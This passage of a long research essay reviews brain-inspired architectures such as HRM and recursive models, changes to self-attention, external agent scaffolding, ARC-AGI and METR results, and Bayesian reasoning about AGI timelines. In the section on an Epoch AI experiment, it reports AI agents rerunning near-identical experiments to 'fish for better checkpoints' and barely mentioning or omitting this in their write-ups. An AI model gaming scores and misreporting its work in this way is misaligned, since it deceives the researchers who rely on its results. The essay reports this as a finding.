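One of the most discussed brain-inspired designs of recent years comes from Sapient Intelligence, a company in Singapore. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) started from the observation that higher areas of the cortex integrate information over longer periods than lower ones. Their model, HRM, has two recurrent networks made of transformer layers, one fast and one slow. The fast network updates its state several times while the slow one stays fixed. The slow network then uses the result to update once and gives the fast one a new starting point. An outer loop repeats this process up to 16 times, and the model learns when to stop.

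HRM has only 27 million weights and trained on about 1,000 puzzles, without first learning from ordinary text. Its best-known result is on ARC-AGI-1, a test in which each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. HRM scored 40.3%, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini at 34.5%. A plain transformer trained on the same puzzles scored less than half as much as HRM. (OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2 Pro reached about 90% in December 2025.)

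Wang and colleagues also compared HRM with the mouse brain. They estimated that the slow network's activity effectively occupied about 90 dimensions and the fast network's about 30. This ratio of 3 is close to the 2.25 found between high-level and low-level areas of the mouse cortex, and it appeared only after training. But they acknowledged that this evidence is correlational, so it can't show that the brain-like division of labour produced the score.

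In ARC Prize's own tests, reported in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, HRM solved 32% of 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 2% of the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The foundation then ran an ablation study, changing one part of the system at a time to see how much each contributes. Replacing the two networks with a plain transformer of the same size, while keeping the outer loop, lowered the score by only about five points. The transformer had not been tuned for the task and HRM did more computation, which may explain part of that gap.

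The outer loop mattered much more. Going from one pass to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score. This probably explains why the plain transformer looked so weak in the original paper, where it lacked both the loop and HRM's hierarchy. Most of the loop's benefit came from using it in training. A model trained with 16 passes but allowed only one at test time still beat a model trained with one pass by more than 15 points.

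ARC Prize found a more serious limit on what HRM shows about general intelligence. The model receives each question with an identification code for the puzzle instead of the puzzle's example pairs. It has to learn during training which rule belongs to which code, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose code it has never seen. When trained only on the examples from the test puzzles, without the 560 other puzzles, HRM still scored 31%, against 41% for the full version. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found the same dependence in HRM's successor, which scored zero without the correct code. These models train on hundreds of altered copies of a new puzzle's examples before attempting it, which a person doesn't need to do.

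### How much of the hierarchy survives

Later models kept the repetition and removed much of the rest of the design. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, which uses one small network to update both states. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (Glass, Zhang and Swoboda, 2026) reduced the two states to one. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) kept two states but focused on making the repeated updates stable.

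| Model | Networks | States | Weights | Sudoku-Extreme | ARC-AGI-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2 | 2 | 27 million | 55.0% | 40.3% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 1 | 2 | 5–7 million | 87.4% | 44.6% |
| Glass and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 5–7 million | 91.2% | 50.0% |
| Shakhvalieva and colleagues | 1 | 2 | 13.6 million | 98.4% | 59.5% |

The training recipes differ from row to row, so we can't tell from the table which change caused which gain. Controlled comparisons give clearer evidence. Shakhvalieva and colleagues compared models with equal numbers of weights and found that a single shared network did better on mazes and ARC-AGI-1, while separate networks did slightly better on Sudoku and the Game of Life, a simulation. The Poggio Lab at MIT reports that one repeated eight-layer network performed about as well on Sudoku as HRM, which has four slow layers and four fast ones.

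In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) examined whether the two networks act as planner and worker. The developing solution was mainly in the slow state on Sudoku, as Wang's team intended, but mainly in the fast state on mazes. Swapping in the fast state from a different maze lowered the share of valid paths by 43 to 56 percentage points from the fourth step on, while swapping the slow state had almost no effect until the final step. Training had evidently divided the work to suit each puzzle.

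Still, one part of the original idea, the slow memory, seems to matter. In Glass and colleagues' model, some entries of the state change completely at every step while others average over dozens of steps, and the network reads its answer only from the slow ones. Without the averaging, the model solved 99% of its training puzzles but only 55% of new ones. It solved 82% of new puzzles when all entries averaged at the same speed, and 91% when they averaged at a range of speeds. Slow memory seems to stop the network from memorising answers, even without a separate planner.

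The strongest evidence for a hierarchy comes from language. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (Han, 2026) compared two ways of reusing the same weights. Repeating one block gave a loss of about 7.6, while a two-speed hierarchy reached 4.18. But a loss of 7.6 means the network typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 2,000. The flat version had barely learned to predict text, so its result may be weak evidence against flat designs in general. An ordinary transformer with separate layers also achieved a loss 0.20 lower than the two-speed model with the same settings.

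### HRM on ordinary language

Sapient has since run a larger comparison. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-weight version of HRM on questions and answers, and trained several rival designs with about the same amount of computation. The table gives results on three of the benchmarks. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, DROP tests reading with some arithmetic, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

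| Model | MMLU | DROP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM, 1 billion weights | 60.7% | 82.2% | 84.5% |
| Transformer, 1 billion weights | 53.2% | 75.3% | 75.1% |
| Deeper transformer, 3 billion weights | 56.7% | 77.0% | 75.7% |

HRM also beat a simple looped transformer on DROP by six points. Unlike Han's flat model, the looped transformer trained successfully, so these substantial gains are stronger evidence that the hierarchy helps.

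However, changing the training helped more than changing the architecture. With ordinary training, the one-billion-weight transformer scored 40.6% on MMLU. Training it only to produce answers, and letting it read each question in both directions, raised that to 53.2%. Switching to HRM then added 7.6 points. The company that invented HRM ran the tests, and ARC Prize's experience with the first version suggests they should be repeated independently. None of the benchmarks measures resistance to distraction. HRM might be better at mathematics because it does more steps of computation with each weight, but no better than a transformer at ignoring the word RED.

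### Designs named after the prefrontal cortex

HRM is modelled on the brain's timing, while other designs try to copy the parts that produce executive control, which is closer to what Suketu Patel wants. In *Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (2023), Taylor Webb and colleagues built a planner from six modules, each a separate use of GPT-4 with its own instructions. One module breaks a problem into smaller goals, another proposes moves, and others predict and evaluate the results. A module named Monitor, based on the anterior cingulate, checks each proposed move against the rules and sends back illegal ones.

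In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one, the planner solved nearly seven times as many three-disc problems as GPT-4 with plain instructions. This shows that dividing control among modules can help. But the planner called GPT-4 many times for each move, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. Naming the modules after brain regions also does not make them work like those regions. Engineers might well have added a check for illegal moves without knowing about the anterior cingulate.

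Work that puts such modules inside the network is at an earlier stage. *A Miniature Brain Transformer* (2026) adds parts modelled on several brain regions, including a working-memory store named after the prefrontal cortex, and tests them on a small artificial benchmark. Removing parts one at a time showed that their contributions did not simply add up. The design does not yet include a conflict monitor like the anterior cingulate or explicit gates like those of the basal ganglia, the parts most relevant to the Stroop task. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that a transformer resembles the hippocampus and has no independent circuit for withholding or releasing information, so it proposes an executive gate separate from self-attention. This architectural proposal does not establish that the gate would help.

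Patel's group had begun exploring such designs by June 2026, according to Dolan, but does not appear to have published one. The direct test of Patel's position, which would compare the same transformer with and without his controller, has therefore yet to appear.

### Changing self-attention itself

Engineers usually change self-attention to make models more efficient or accurate rather than to imitate the brain, but some of their changes address the weaknesses that critics point to.

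The Differential Transformer, which Tianzhu Ye and colleagues at Microsoft and Tsinghua University introduced in 2024, reduces the small shares of weight that softmax leaves on distractors. It computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts one from the other:

$$\left(\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_1K_1^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right) - \lambda\,\text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_2K_2^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\right)V$$

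The network learns both sets of queries and keys, as well as $\lambda$, which controls how much to subtract. Suppose an instruction gets 13% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens, and 999 distractors share the rest equally. If the second set spreads its weight evenly and $\lambda$ is 0.8, subtraction removes more than nine tenths of each distractor's weight and almost none of the instruction's, leaving the instruction with about 65% of the remaining weight. A token's net weight can also be negative, which is impossible with ordinary softmax.

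Ye and colleagues trained a Differential Transformer and an ordinary one, each with 3 billion weights, and hid facts in texts of about 4,000 tokens. When a text contained six such facts and the question asked for two of them, the Differential Transformer answered correctly 85% of the time and the ordinary one 55%. This is the clearest improvement in resisting irrelevant material among the changes to self-attention described here. It is less clear that the design would help with the Stroop task. Subtracting one set of attention weights from the other works best on attention that both sets assign in the same way, such as a small amount spread over filler. A printed colour word is a strong signal that is useful in most other texts, so subtraction may not remove it.

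Gated attention multiplies each part of a self-attention head's output by a learned value between 0 and 1, so a head with nothing useful to add can contribute almost nothing. Without a gate, softmax still forces the head to put its weight somewhere, and trained models often put it on the first token of the text. In 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team compared more than thirty variants in models with up to 15 billion parameters, trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The best gate reduced the average weight on the first token from about 47% to 5%, raised MMLU scores by about two points and made the models better at handling texts longer than those in training. This resembles the gating that neuroscientists describe, but the gate is computed from the same vectors as everything else, and no separate representation of the goal controls it.

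Sparse attention mostly makes models cheaper to run. For each new token, DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, uses a lightweight scoring step to pick 2,048 earlier tokens, then applies full self-attention only to those. This is closer to what Helgason meant by attention, since most of the computation goes to a selected part of the input. DeepSeek deliberately kept the training similar to that of its previous model. The two models scored roughly the same, and DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half.

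Linear attention replaces the comparison with every earlier token by a running summary of fixed size. The computation needed for each new token then stays the same however long the text gets, but the summary can lose details, including instructions. Many developers therefore combine linear attention with ordinary self-attention. Moonshot's Kimi Linear, from October 2025, uses linear attention in three of every four layers and ordinary self-attention in the fourth. Moonshot reported that it matched or beat a model using only ordinary self-attention under the same training conditions, and could produce text up to six times as fast when working with a million tokens.

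MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reached a different conclusion that month and returned to full self-attention for its M2 model after using a hybrid in M1. Its engineers said that hybrids had matched full attention on common benchmarks but were worse at reasoning through several dependent steps in larger models. If they are right, small experiments can miss a loss of ability, and presumably a gain too.

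Few of these experiments test executive functions. *Small transformer architectures for task switching* (Gros, 2025) is an exception. In its task, a stream of symbols contains occasional signals telling the network to switch between simple jobs, such as adding numbers or copying a sequence backwards. Standard transformers did only modestly well, as did recurrent networks and simple networks with neither attention nor recurrence. A transformer with changes to its handling of position and its self-attention formula reached about 95%, without a dedicated controller. The details of self-attention can therefore make a large difference to task switching, at least in very small networks.

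### Control from outside the network

Software can also provide some executive control without changing the model. It can store the plan, run checks, and repeat the goal in the model's input whenever the model might have drifted from it. Whether this counts towards AGI depends on the definition, but its practical value is easier to measure.

ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop" in its review of that year's contest. In one example, the company Poetiq built software that has Google's Gemini 3 Pro propose a solution to an ARC puzzle, tests it against the examples, and sends the errors back for another attempt. The software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from about 81 cents to about $30. Extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because Google's Deep Think version of Gemini 3 cost about $77 per puzzle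 and solved 45%. The comparison is approximate because Deep Think also uses a different method.

Checking is unusually easy here because the examples show immediately whether a rule is wrong. Long projects rarely offer such clear feedback, so their software has to focus on keeping track of the plan. In July 2025, Yichao Ji of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, explained that its agent makes about 50 tool calls in a typical task and keeps rewriting a to-do list. Each rewrite puts the goal at the end of the text, close to where the model produces its next token. That November, Anthropic described a similar approach for programming projects too long for one session. An initial agent lists more than 200 features, all marked as unfinished, and later agents work through them one at a time and leave notes for their successors. Without this, agents tried to do everything at once or declared a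 half-built program finished.

These are plausible accounts of executive control supplied from outside the model, but neither company published a controlled comparison showing how much the lists helped. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* reports a controlled comparison in which a short added instruction greatly helped the two stronger models but hardly helped the two weakest. Outside control seems to help only models that can already follow it.

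*Beyond Scaling* (2026) argues for deliberately including this layer in the design. It compares language models to patients with prefrontal damage, who speak fluently and know a great deal but fail to carry out plans, and proposes an "artificial prefrontal cortex" to break down goals, manage working memory and choose tools. The comparison has the same weakness as before, since a network can fail at plans for other reasons. But if the proposal is right about the benefits, software engineers could build an AGI's controller without changing the transformer inside it.

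### What a fair test would need

To find out whether a mechanism for executive control helps, researchers would have to train the same network with and without it, using the same data, the same amount of computation and equal tuning. Research on HRM and its successors shows how easily a comparison can go wrong when one of these conditions isn't met.

Tuning alone can outweigh the effect of a new architecture. Glass and colleagues found a mistake in how earlier researchers had prepared rotated and reflected mazes for training the Tiny Recursive Model. Correcting it, along with other changes to the training, raised that model's score from the published 85.3% to 94.5%, about the same as the score of their own design. Scores also depend on chance. Two runs of the Tiny Recursive Model on Sudoku that differed only in their random starting points finished at 70.0% and 84.6%. Shakhvalieva and colleagues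 found that processing the same 8,192 examples in four portions instead of all at once lowered accuracy on a harder version of the Game of Life from 63% to 38%. A team that spent much longer tuning its new controller than the ordinary transformer could easily produce a gap larger than most of those reported here.

The ordinary network also has to be able to partly pass the test. In *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026) added an extra level of nested updates to HRM and two related models and found no consistent advantage. But they were limited to a single graphics processor, and every version solved almost no puzzles, so a real advantage might not have shown up. They recommend starting with a baseline that works, using several random starting points, and deciding in advance what result would count for or against the idea.

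Tests of executive control should include conflicts unlike those in training, since Patel expects ordinary networks to learn only the ones they practise. They should also compare networks of several sizes. Built-in structure helped vision networks when examples were scarce but hindered them when examples were plentiful, and the same could happen with a controller. Work by Traylor and colleagues complicates the comparison, because a plain transformer that develops its own gates during training no longer lacks the mechanism. *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025) has roughly the right design. It trains image-classifying transformers from scratch with and without a module based on a theory of how the brain monitors its own attention, but image classification is a poor test of holding a goal.

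Nobody appears to have run such a test of executive control at large scale. Engineers run them for other mechanisms, as DeepSeek did with sparse attention in a model with more than 600 billion weights. The nearest equivalent for brain-inspired designs is HRM-Text, which has a billion weights and tests a hierarchy of speeds instead of a controller. Training it took about 10^21 arithmetic operations, while GPT-4 took roughly 20,000 times as many. At the smaller scale, cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Training HRM-Text once cost about $1,500, so five runs with a controller and five without would cost around $15,000, plus the cost of tuning both versions equally.

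## What benchmark failures imply for AGI forecasts

Nobody has trained the same large model with and without a controller, so people who forecast AGI have to rely on indirect evidence, often a test that current models fail. They take the failure as evidence that the models lack an ability, attribute the lack to the architecture, and conclude that AGI is far off. François Chollet and his colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation made an argument of this kind in 2024, which we can now check against two years of results.

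### The ARC-AGI record

Chollet published the ARC puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system handles problems that nobody could have prepared it for. Each puzzle has its own rule, and solving it takes only ideas that most children have by the age of four, such as what counts as an object. Two people who tried the original hidden puzzles scored 97% and 98%. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020. The winner of that year's contest scored 20% with a brute-force search through simple programs, and by the start of 2024 the record had risen only to 33%.

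Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Prize 2024*, called the poor results of leading systems "clear evidence of the conceptual limitations hindering AGI progress". They argued that an ordinary network, whose weights are frozen after training, can only relate a new puzzle to things it has already seen. No frozen network that produced the answer grid directly had scored above 11%, while one team that kept training its network on each puzzle's examples reached 55.5%.

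*ARC Prize 2024: Technical Report* described the ARC-AGI benchmark as still unbeaten on 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% in a run with 172 times as much computation. Chollet pointed out that the GPT models had taken four years to get from 0% to 5%, and wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

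o3 differed from GPT-4o in its reasoning training and in the heavy spending on each puzzle. Their pretraining loss was almost the same, so larger pretraining runs do not explain the jump. OpenAI had also trained the high-scoring version on many of the public ARC puzzles, and the o3 it released the following April scored only about 53%. Even in March 2026, models that answered without written reasoning did poorly on ARC-AGI-1.

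Chollet and colleagues were therefore right that bigger pretraining runs would not be enough. Their prediction that every leading system would adopt some form of search at run time within one to two years was also close. But developers found what was missing in a new way of training and running language models, apparently without needing a new architecture. This is a problem for Suketu Patel's argument, because the evidence for a built-in limit looked stronger here than it does for the Stroop task. Models had grown enormously for four years and kept failing, but this ruled out only one way of improving transformers, which was making them bigger.

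ARC Prize released a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Plain language models scored 0% and reasoning models scored in the single digits. By December the best systems had reached about 54%, one of them with the help of Poetiq's checking software, and in February 2026 an updated version of Google's Deep Think scored 84.6%. Deep Think reasons at great length, so the gains on ARC-AGI-2 also came at least partly from reasoning, with some help from scaffolding such as Poetiq's.

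ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is more relevant to executive control. It consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal, and change plans when something unexpected happens. At launch every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. At the beginning of June, Claude Opus 4.8 held the record at 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9%.

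In the standard set-up, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. For the higher score, OpenAI's own software kept Astra's hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort, which ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with notes only. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored 96.7% even with the effort set to "none". Good memory between moves seems to have made longer reasoning almost unnecessary.

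Whether the 99.9% score counts depends on one's view of scaffolding. The Decoder reports Chollet's view that AGI should not need hand-crafted help, since ordinary people can play these games without instructions or tools. But people also remember their earlier thoughts while they play, and OpenAI's software was not written specially for the games. If the standard is to give people and machines equivalent general tools, the higher score seems fair. ARC Prize reports both scores and thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard set-up.

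Support tailored to the games seems to have mattered less. ARC Prize (2026) describes the winners of a mid-year contest for open-source entries. The first-place team, Tufa Labs, gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model little more than a place to write and run Python. The team found that hand-made tools made the model perform worse, and credited its gains to better base models and the ability to see images. The third-place entrant built a framework that generated candidate moves and used an arbiter to choose among them, but got the best score with all of that switched off.

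Even Astra's lower score, 62.7%, is about forty times the June record, so much of the improvement must have come from the model. It is less clear which part of its training was responsible. As thezvi notes, pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3, so Astra benefited from that as well as from reasoning training. OpenAI has not published Astra's architecture, so a change to self-attention may also have helped. Nobody has reported that Astra contains a component modelled on executive control.

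Mathematics followed a similar course. FrontierMath is a set of math problems from the research group Epoch AI, and its hardest tier, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

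| Test | Early score | Later score | Likely main sources of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) | Reasoning training, heavy computation per puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Single digits (March 2025) | 84.6% (Deep Think, February 2026) | Reasoning, some scaffolding |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Below 1% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | A better model, then preserved memory |
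| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | A better model, probably with both kinds of training |

Not every failure will necessarily disappear like this. Developers work hardest on famous tests, and mathematics and puzzles suit reinforcement learning unusually well. The tests in the table are also a biased sample, chosen because their scores rose sharply. Some lesser-known weaknesses have been harder to fix. In CogBattery, for example, the larger open models accepted more false matches on the 2-back task than the smaller ones did.

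### How much a failure should change our minds

Bayes' rule gives a way of working out what a failed test is worth. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.4 chance that the transformer has a built-in limit that prevents reliable executive control. If the limit exists, a model will very probably fail a hard conflict test, say with a probability of 0.9. If it does not, the model might still fail because of a weak image encoder, an unlucky prompt or too little practice, so let that probability be 0.6. These numbers, like all those in the examples below, are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. After seeing the model fail, the person should believe in the limit with probability

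$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.36}{0.72} = 0.5$$

So a dramatic failure raises the belief only from 0.4 to 0.5, because the failure was fairly likely anyway. A deeper failure is stronger evidence only if it is harder to explain without the limit. Patel's team ran its control tests to make the failure harder to explain that way, and someone impressed by them might lower the 0.6 probability of failure without the limit. Someone impressed by the evidence about image encoders would raise it.

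Passing the test would be much more informative. Under the same assumptions, a model passes with probability 0.1 if the limit exists and 0.4 if it does not, so a pass would lower the probability that the limit exists from 0.4 to about 0.14. This is a good reason to repeat the long Stroop lists on the models of late 2026. A failure would also be stronger evidence now than in 2024, since developers have had two more years to fix causes of failure other than a built-in limit. If a current model without such a limit had only a 0.2 chance of failing, a failure would raise the probability that the limit exists from 0.4 to 0.75.

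Further failures on similar tests add less evidence than they seem to. A second failure independent of the first would raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.6. But when two tests use the same models and pass images through the same encoder, the models can fail both for the same mundane reason, in which case the second failure adds little evidence.

### Whether laboratory failures predict failure at long work

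Patel cares about the Stroop task mainly because he predicts that the same weakness will spoil long projects. The best-known measure of long work is the time horizon, which METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR records how long skilled people take to do over a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It then gives the tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is one half. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and the agent is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes.

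METR's time horizon is relevant to goal-keeping because an agent that forgets what it is trying to do will make little progress on what METR counts as a long task. These tasks typically resemble debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only in light of what the programmer has already tried. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because they could easily be split up.

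In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. If an agent has a constant risk of making an unrecoverable mistake in each hour of human-equivalent work, a one-hour horizon implies a 50% risk per hour, and a 27-hour horizon implies about 2.5%.

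Real agents, however, do not fail at random like this. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. If lapses of attention were the main problem, we would expect mixed results across attempts on most tasks. Consistent failure suggests that the agent lacked a particular skill or piece of knowledge, although a task might also contain something that distracts it every time.

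At OpenAI, task length also seems to matter less than a constant risk of failure per hour would predict. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. With a constant risk, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, giving about 21% instead of 35%. The kind of work mattered more. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, so they may have kept long tasks that agents seemed unlikely to complete, which would have inflated the 35% figure.

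Time horizons have weaknesses as evidence, some of them large. METR runs each model inside software that gives it tools and manages its steps, so Patel could argue that the horizon measures this scaffolding. The exact lengths are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

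A more serious problem is that the tasks are cleaner than real work. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, pointed out that models with an hour-long horizon had not automated most hour-long work. *Against the METR graph*, a critique in the AI newsletter Transformer, notes that in METR's original study no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes inside Google and about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, even after allowing for ambiguous requests. He estimates that METR's trend would predict tasks 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to the problem, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. The rest presumably reflects a real shortfall in the agents' performance.

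Weak goal-keeping could contribute to that gap, but METR's latest results on open-ended tasks point to poor judgement as another cause. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found no useful designs among the new AI tests that models proposed, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such tasks because nobody has a program that checks whether an idea for an experiment is good. Scoring a short philosophical argument hardly requires holding a goal for hours, so the models probably lacked judgement there.

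### An invention test that went badly

The most relevant contrary evidence comes from Epoch AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to do a research project from beginning to end. They chose a recent training method called SDPO, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and two models whose training data did not include it. Each model had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a method that beat a strong existing one. Owen and Bye then compared the improvement with SDPO's.

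On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol got 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and the figure dropped to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar amounts of time and excluded what fell outside the task. Claude Fable 5 did not improve on the baseline. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get a better score by chance, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own.

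One could see this as the Stroop problem on a larger scale. The models were told to find a useful method, and the score was only a sign of having found one, but training had given them a strong habit of raising scores. When a higher score no longer indicated a useful method, they followed the habit. If that is what happened, executive control matters for research, and written reasoning did not provide it. Owen and Bye are more cautious and say that the behaviour may have been deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Students and scientists also massage their results, and we do not usually attribute that to weak attention.

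Even models that had probably seen SDPO in their training data could not fully match it. Fable 5.1 started to implement the method but gave up after several discouraging experiments. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a version based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. This suggests that models are limited by their ability to carry out ideas as well as their ability to come up with them. Fable 5.1 may have given up early because it failed to hold a goal, or it may have reasonably decided to stop because its experiments were not working.

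### Distraction in long texts

Other benchmarks test distraction more directly by hiding a fact the model needs in a long text. In 2025 Ali Modarressi and colleagues published NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the question shares almost no words with the fact that answers it, so a model cannot find the fact by matching words. GPT-4o answered 99.3% of the questions correctly in texts of about 1,000 tokens. When the same facts and questions came with more irrelevant text, for a total of 32,000 tokens, its accuracy fell to 69.7%.

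Later that year Kelly Hong and colleagues at Chroma, a database company, tested 18 models and called the decline "context rot". Adding one passage that resembled the answer but was wrong reduced the models' accuracy, and adding four reduced it further. In another experiment, the models answered questions about long conversation records, which averaged about 113,000 tokens, and did much better when given only the few hundred relevant tokens.

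This gives Patel some support, since irrelevant material evidently interferes with what models do. But the two studies mostly measure how well a model finds a fact, and keeping to an instruction may be easier or harder. Neither study covers a model from 2026. Time horizons were growing quickly in the same years, so agents must have been getting around the problem, perhaps by keeping the text short. Tufa Labs' agent deletes its oldest messages while keeping the basic instructions, and OpenAI's software condenses long conversations. People do something similar when they clear a desk before starting work, but most could also work at the untidy desk.

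### From a belief about architecture to a date

Suppose now that the evidence persuades someone that AGI needs a new mechanism for executive control. How far should this push back the date? Let the chance of AGI by some given year be 0.6 if nothing new is needed. If a new mechanism is needed, let there be a 0.5 chance that someone finds it in time, after which the chance of AGI is again 0.6. If *q* is the person's belief that the mechanism is needed, the forecast is

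$$0.6\,(1-q) + 0.6 \times 0.5\,q$$

The forecast is 0.48 when *q* is 0.4 and 0.36 when *q* is 0.8, so doubling the belief that transformers lack something essential lowers the forecast by only 12 percentage points. The failed test in the earlier example, which raised that belief from 0.4 to 0.5, lowers the forecast by three points.

The other assumption, about how easily researchers could find the mechanism, has a larger effect. The table varies both, again with illustrative numbers.

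| Belief that a new mechanism is needed | Forecast if the chance of finding it in time is 0.1 | If it is 0.5 | If it is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

Who is right about the architecture matters a great deal in the first column but hardly at all in the last. So someone who expects AGI to be far off because models fail the Stroop task must also argue that the missing mechanism will be hard to find. One reason to think so is that psychologists disagree about how executive control works in people. But engineers already know how to train gates, slow memories and subtractive self-attention at some scale, and the reasoning models of late 2024 arrived very soon after Chollet and colleagues described what was missing.

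The calculation treats finding the mechanism and solving the rest of AGI as independent, but they are related. A mechanism found in the last month before the deadline leaves no time to use it, so the chance of AGI after finding one should be somewhat lower than 0.6. But when AI research moves fast, both the mechanism and the other missing pieces tend to arrive early.

### AI systems as the discoverers

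AI systems might find the missing mechanism themselves, or help people find it faster. Suppose researchers have a 0.5 chance of finding it in a given period at today's pace, and the chance of success is the same each month. Working twice as fast would raise their chance to 0.75, because they would do two periods' work in one. For someone who is 0.8 sure that the mechanism is needed, the forecast would rise from 0.36 back to 0.48. In this example, doubling research speed cancels out the effect of doubling the belief in an architectural limit from 0.4 to 0.8.

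According to Naam's summary, METR found that an index of capabilities inside Anthropic was rising 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration by October 2026. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam also cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the speed-up.

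Faster research does not necessarily produce new ideas, either. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, describes what OpenAI's researchers said when the company asked them where the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had come from. Those who worked on safety and post-training credited people with all the main ideas. Some pretraining specialists said they had developed solutions together with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. The staff still thought they were better than the models at choosing which ideas are worth testing, though one was not at all sure this would last.

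AI agents may be better suited to the search for a controller than to most research, because much of that search consists of training small networks with and without a component and comparing the scores. Agents are already good at improving a number that a program can calculate. But in such comparisons, two runs of the same network can differ by more than ten points by chance. Epoch AI's agents exploited that kind of chance variation, so someone would have to check agents' work carefully.

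### What researchers and forecasters expect

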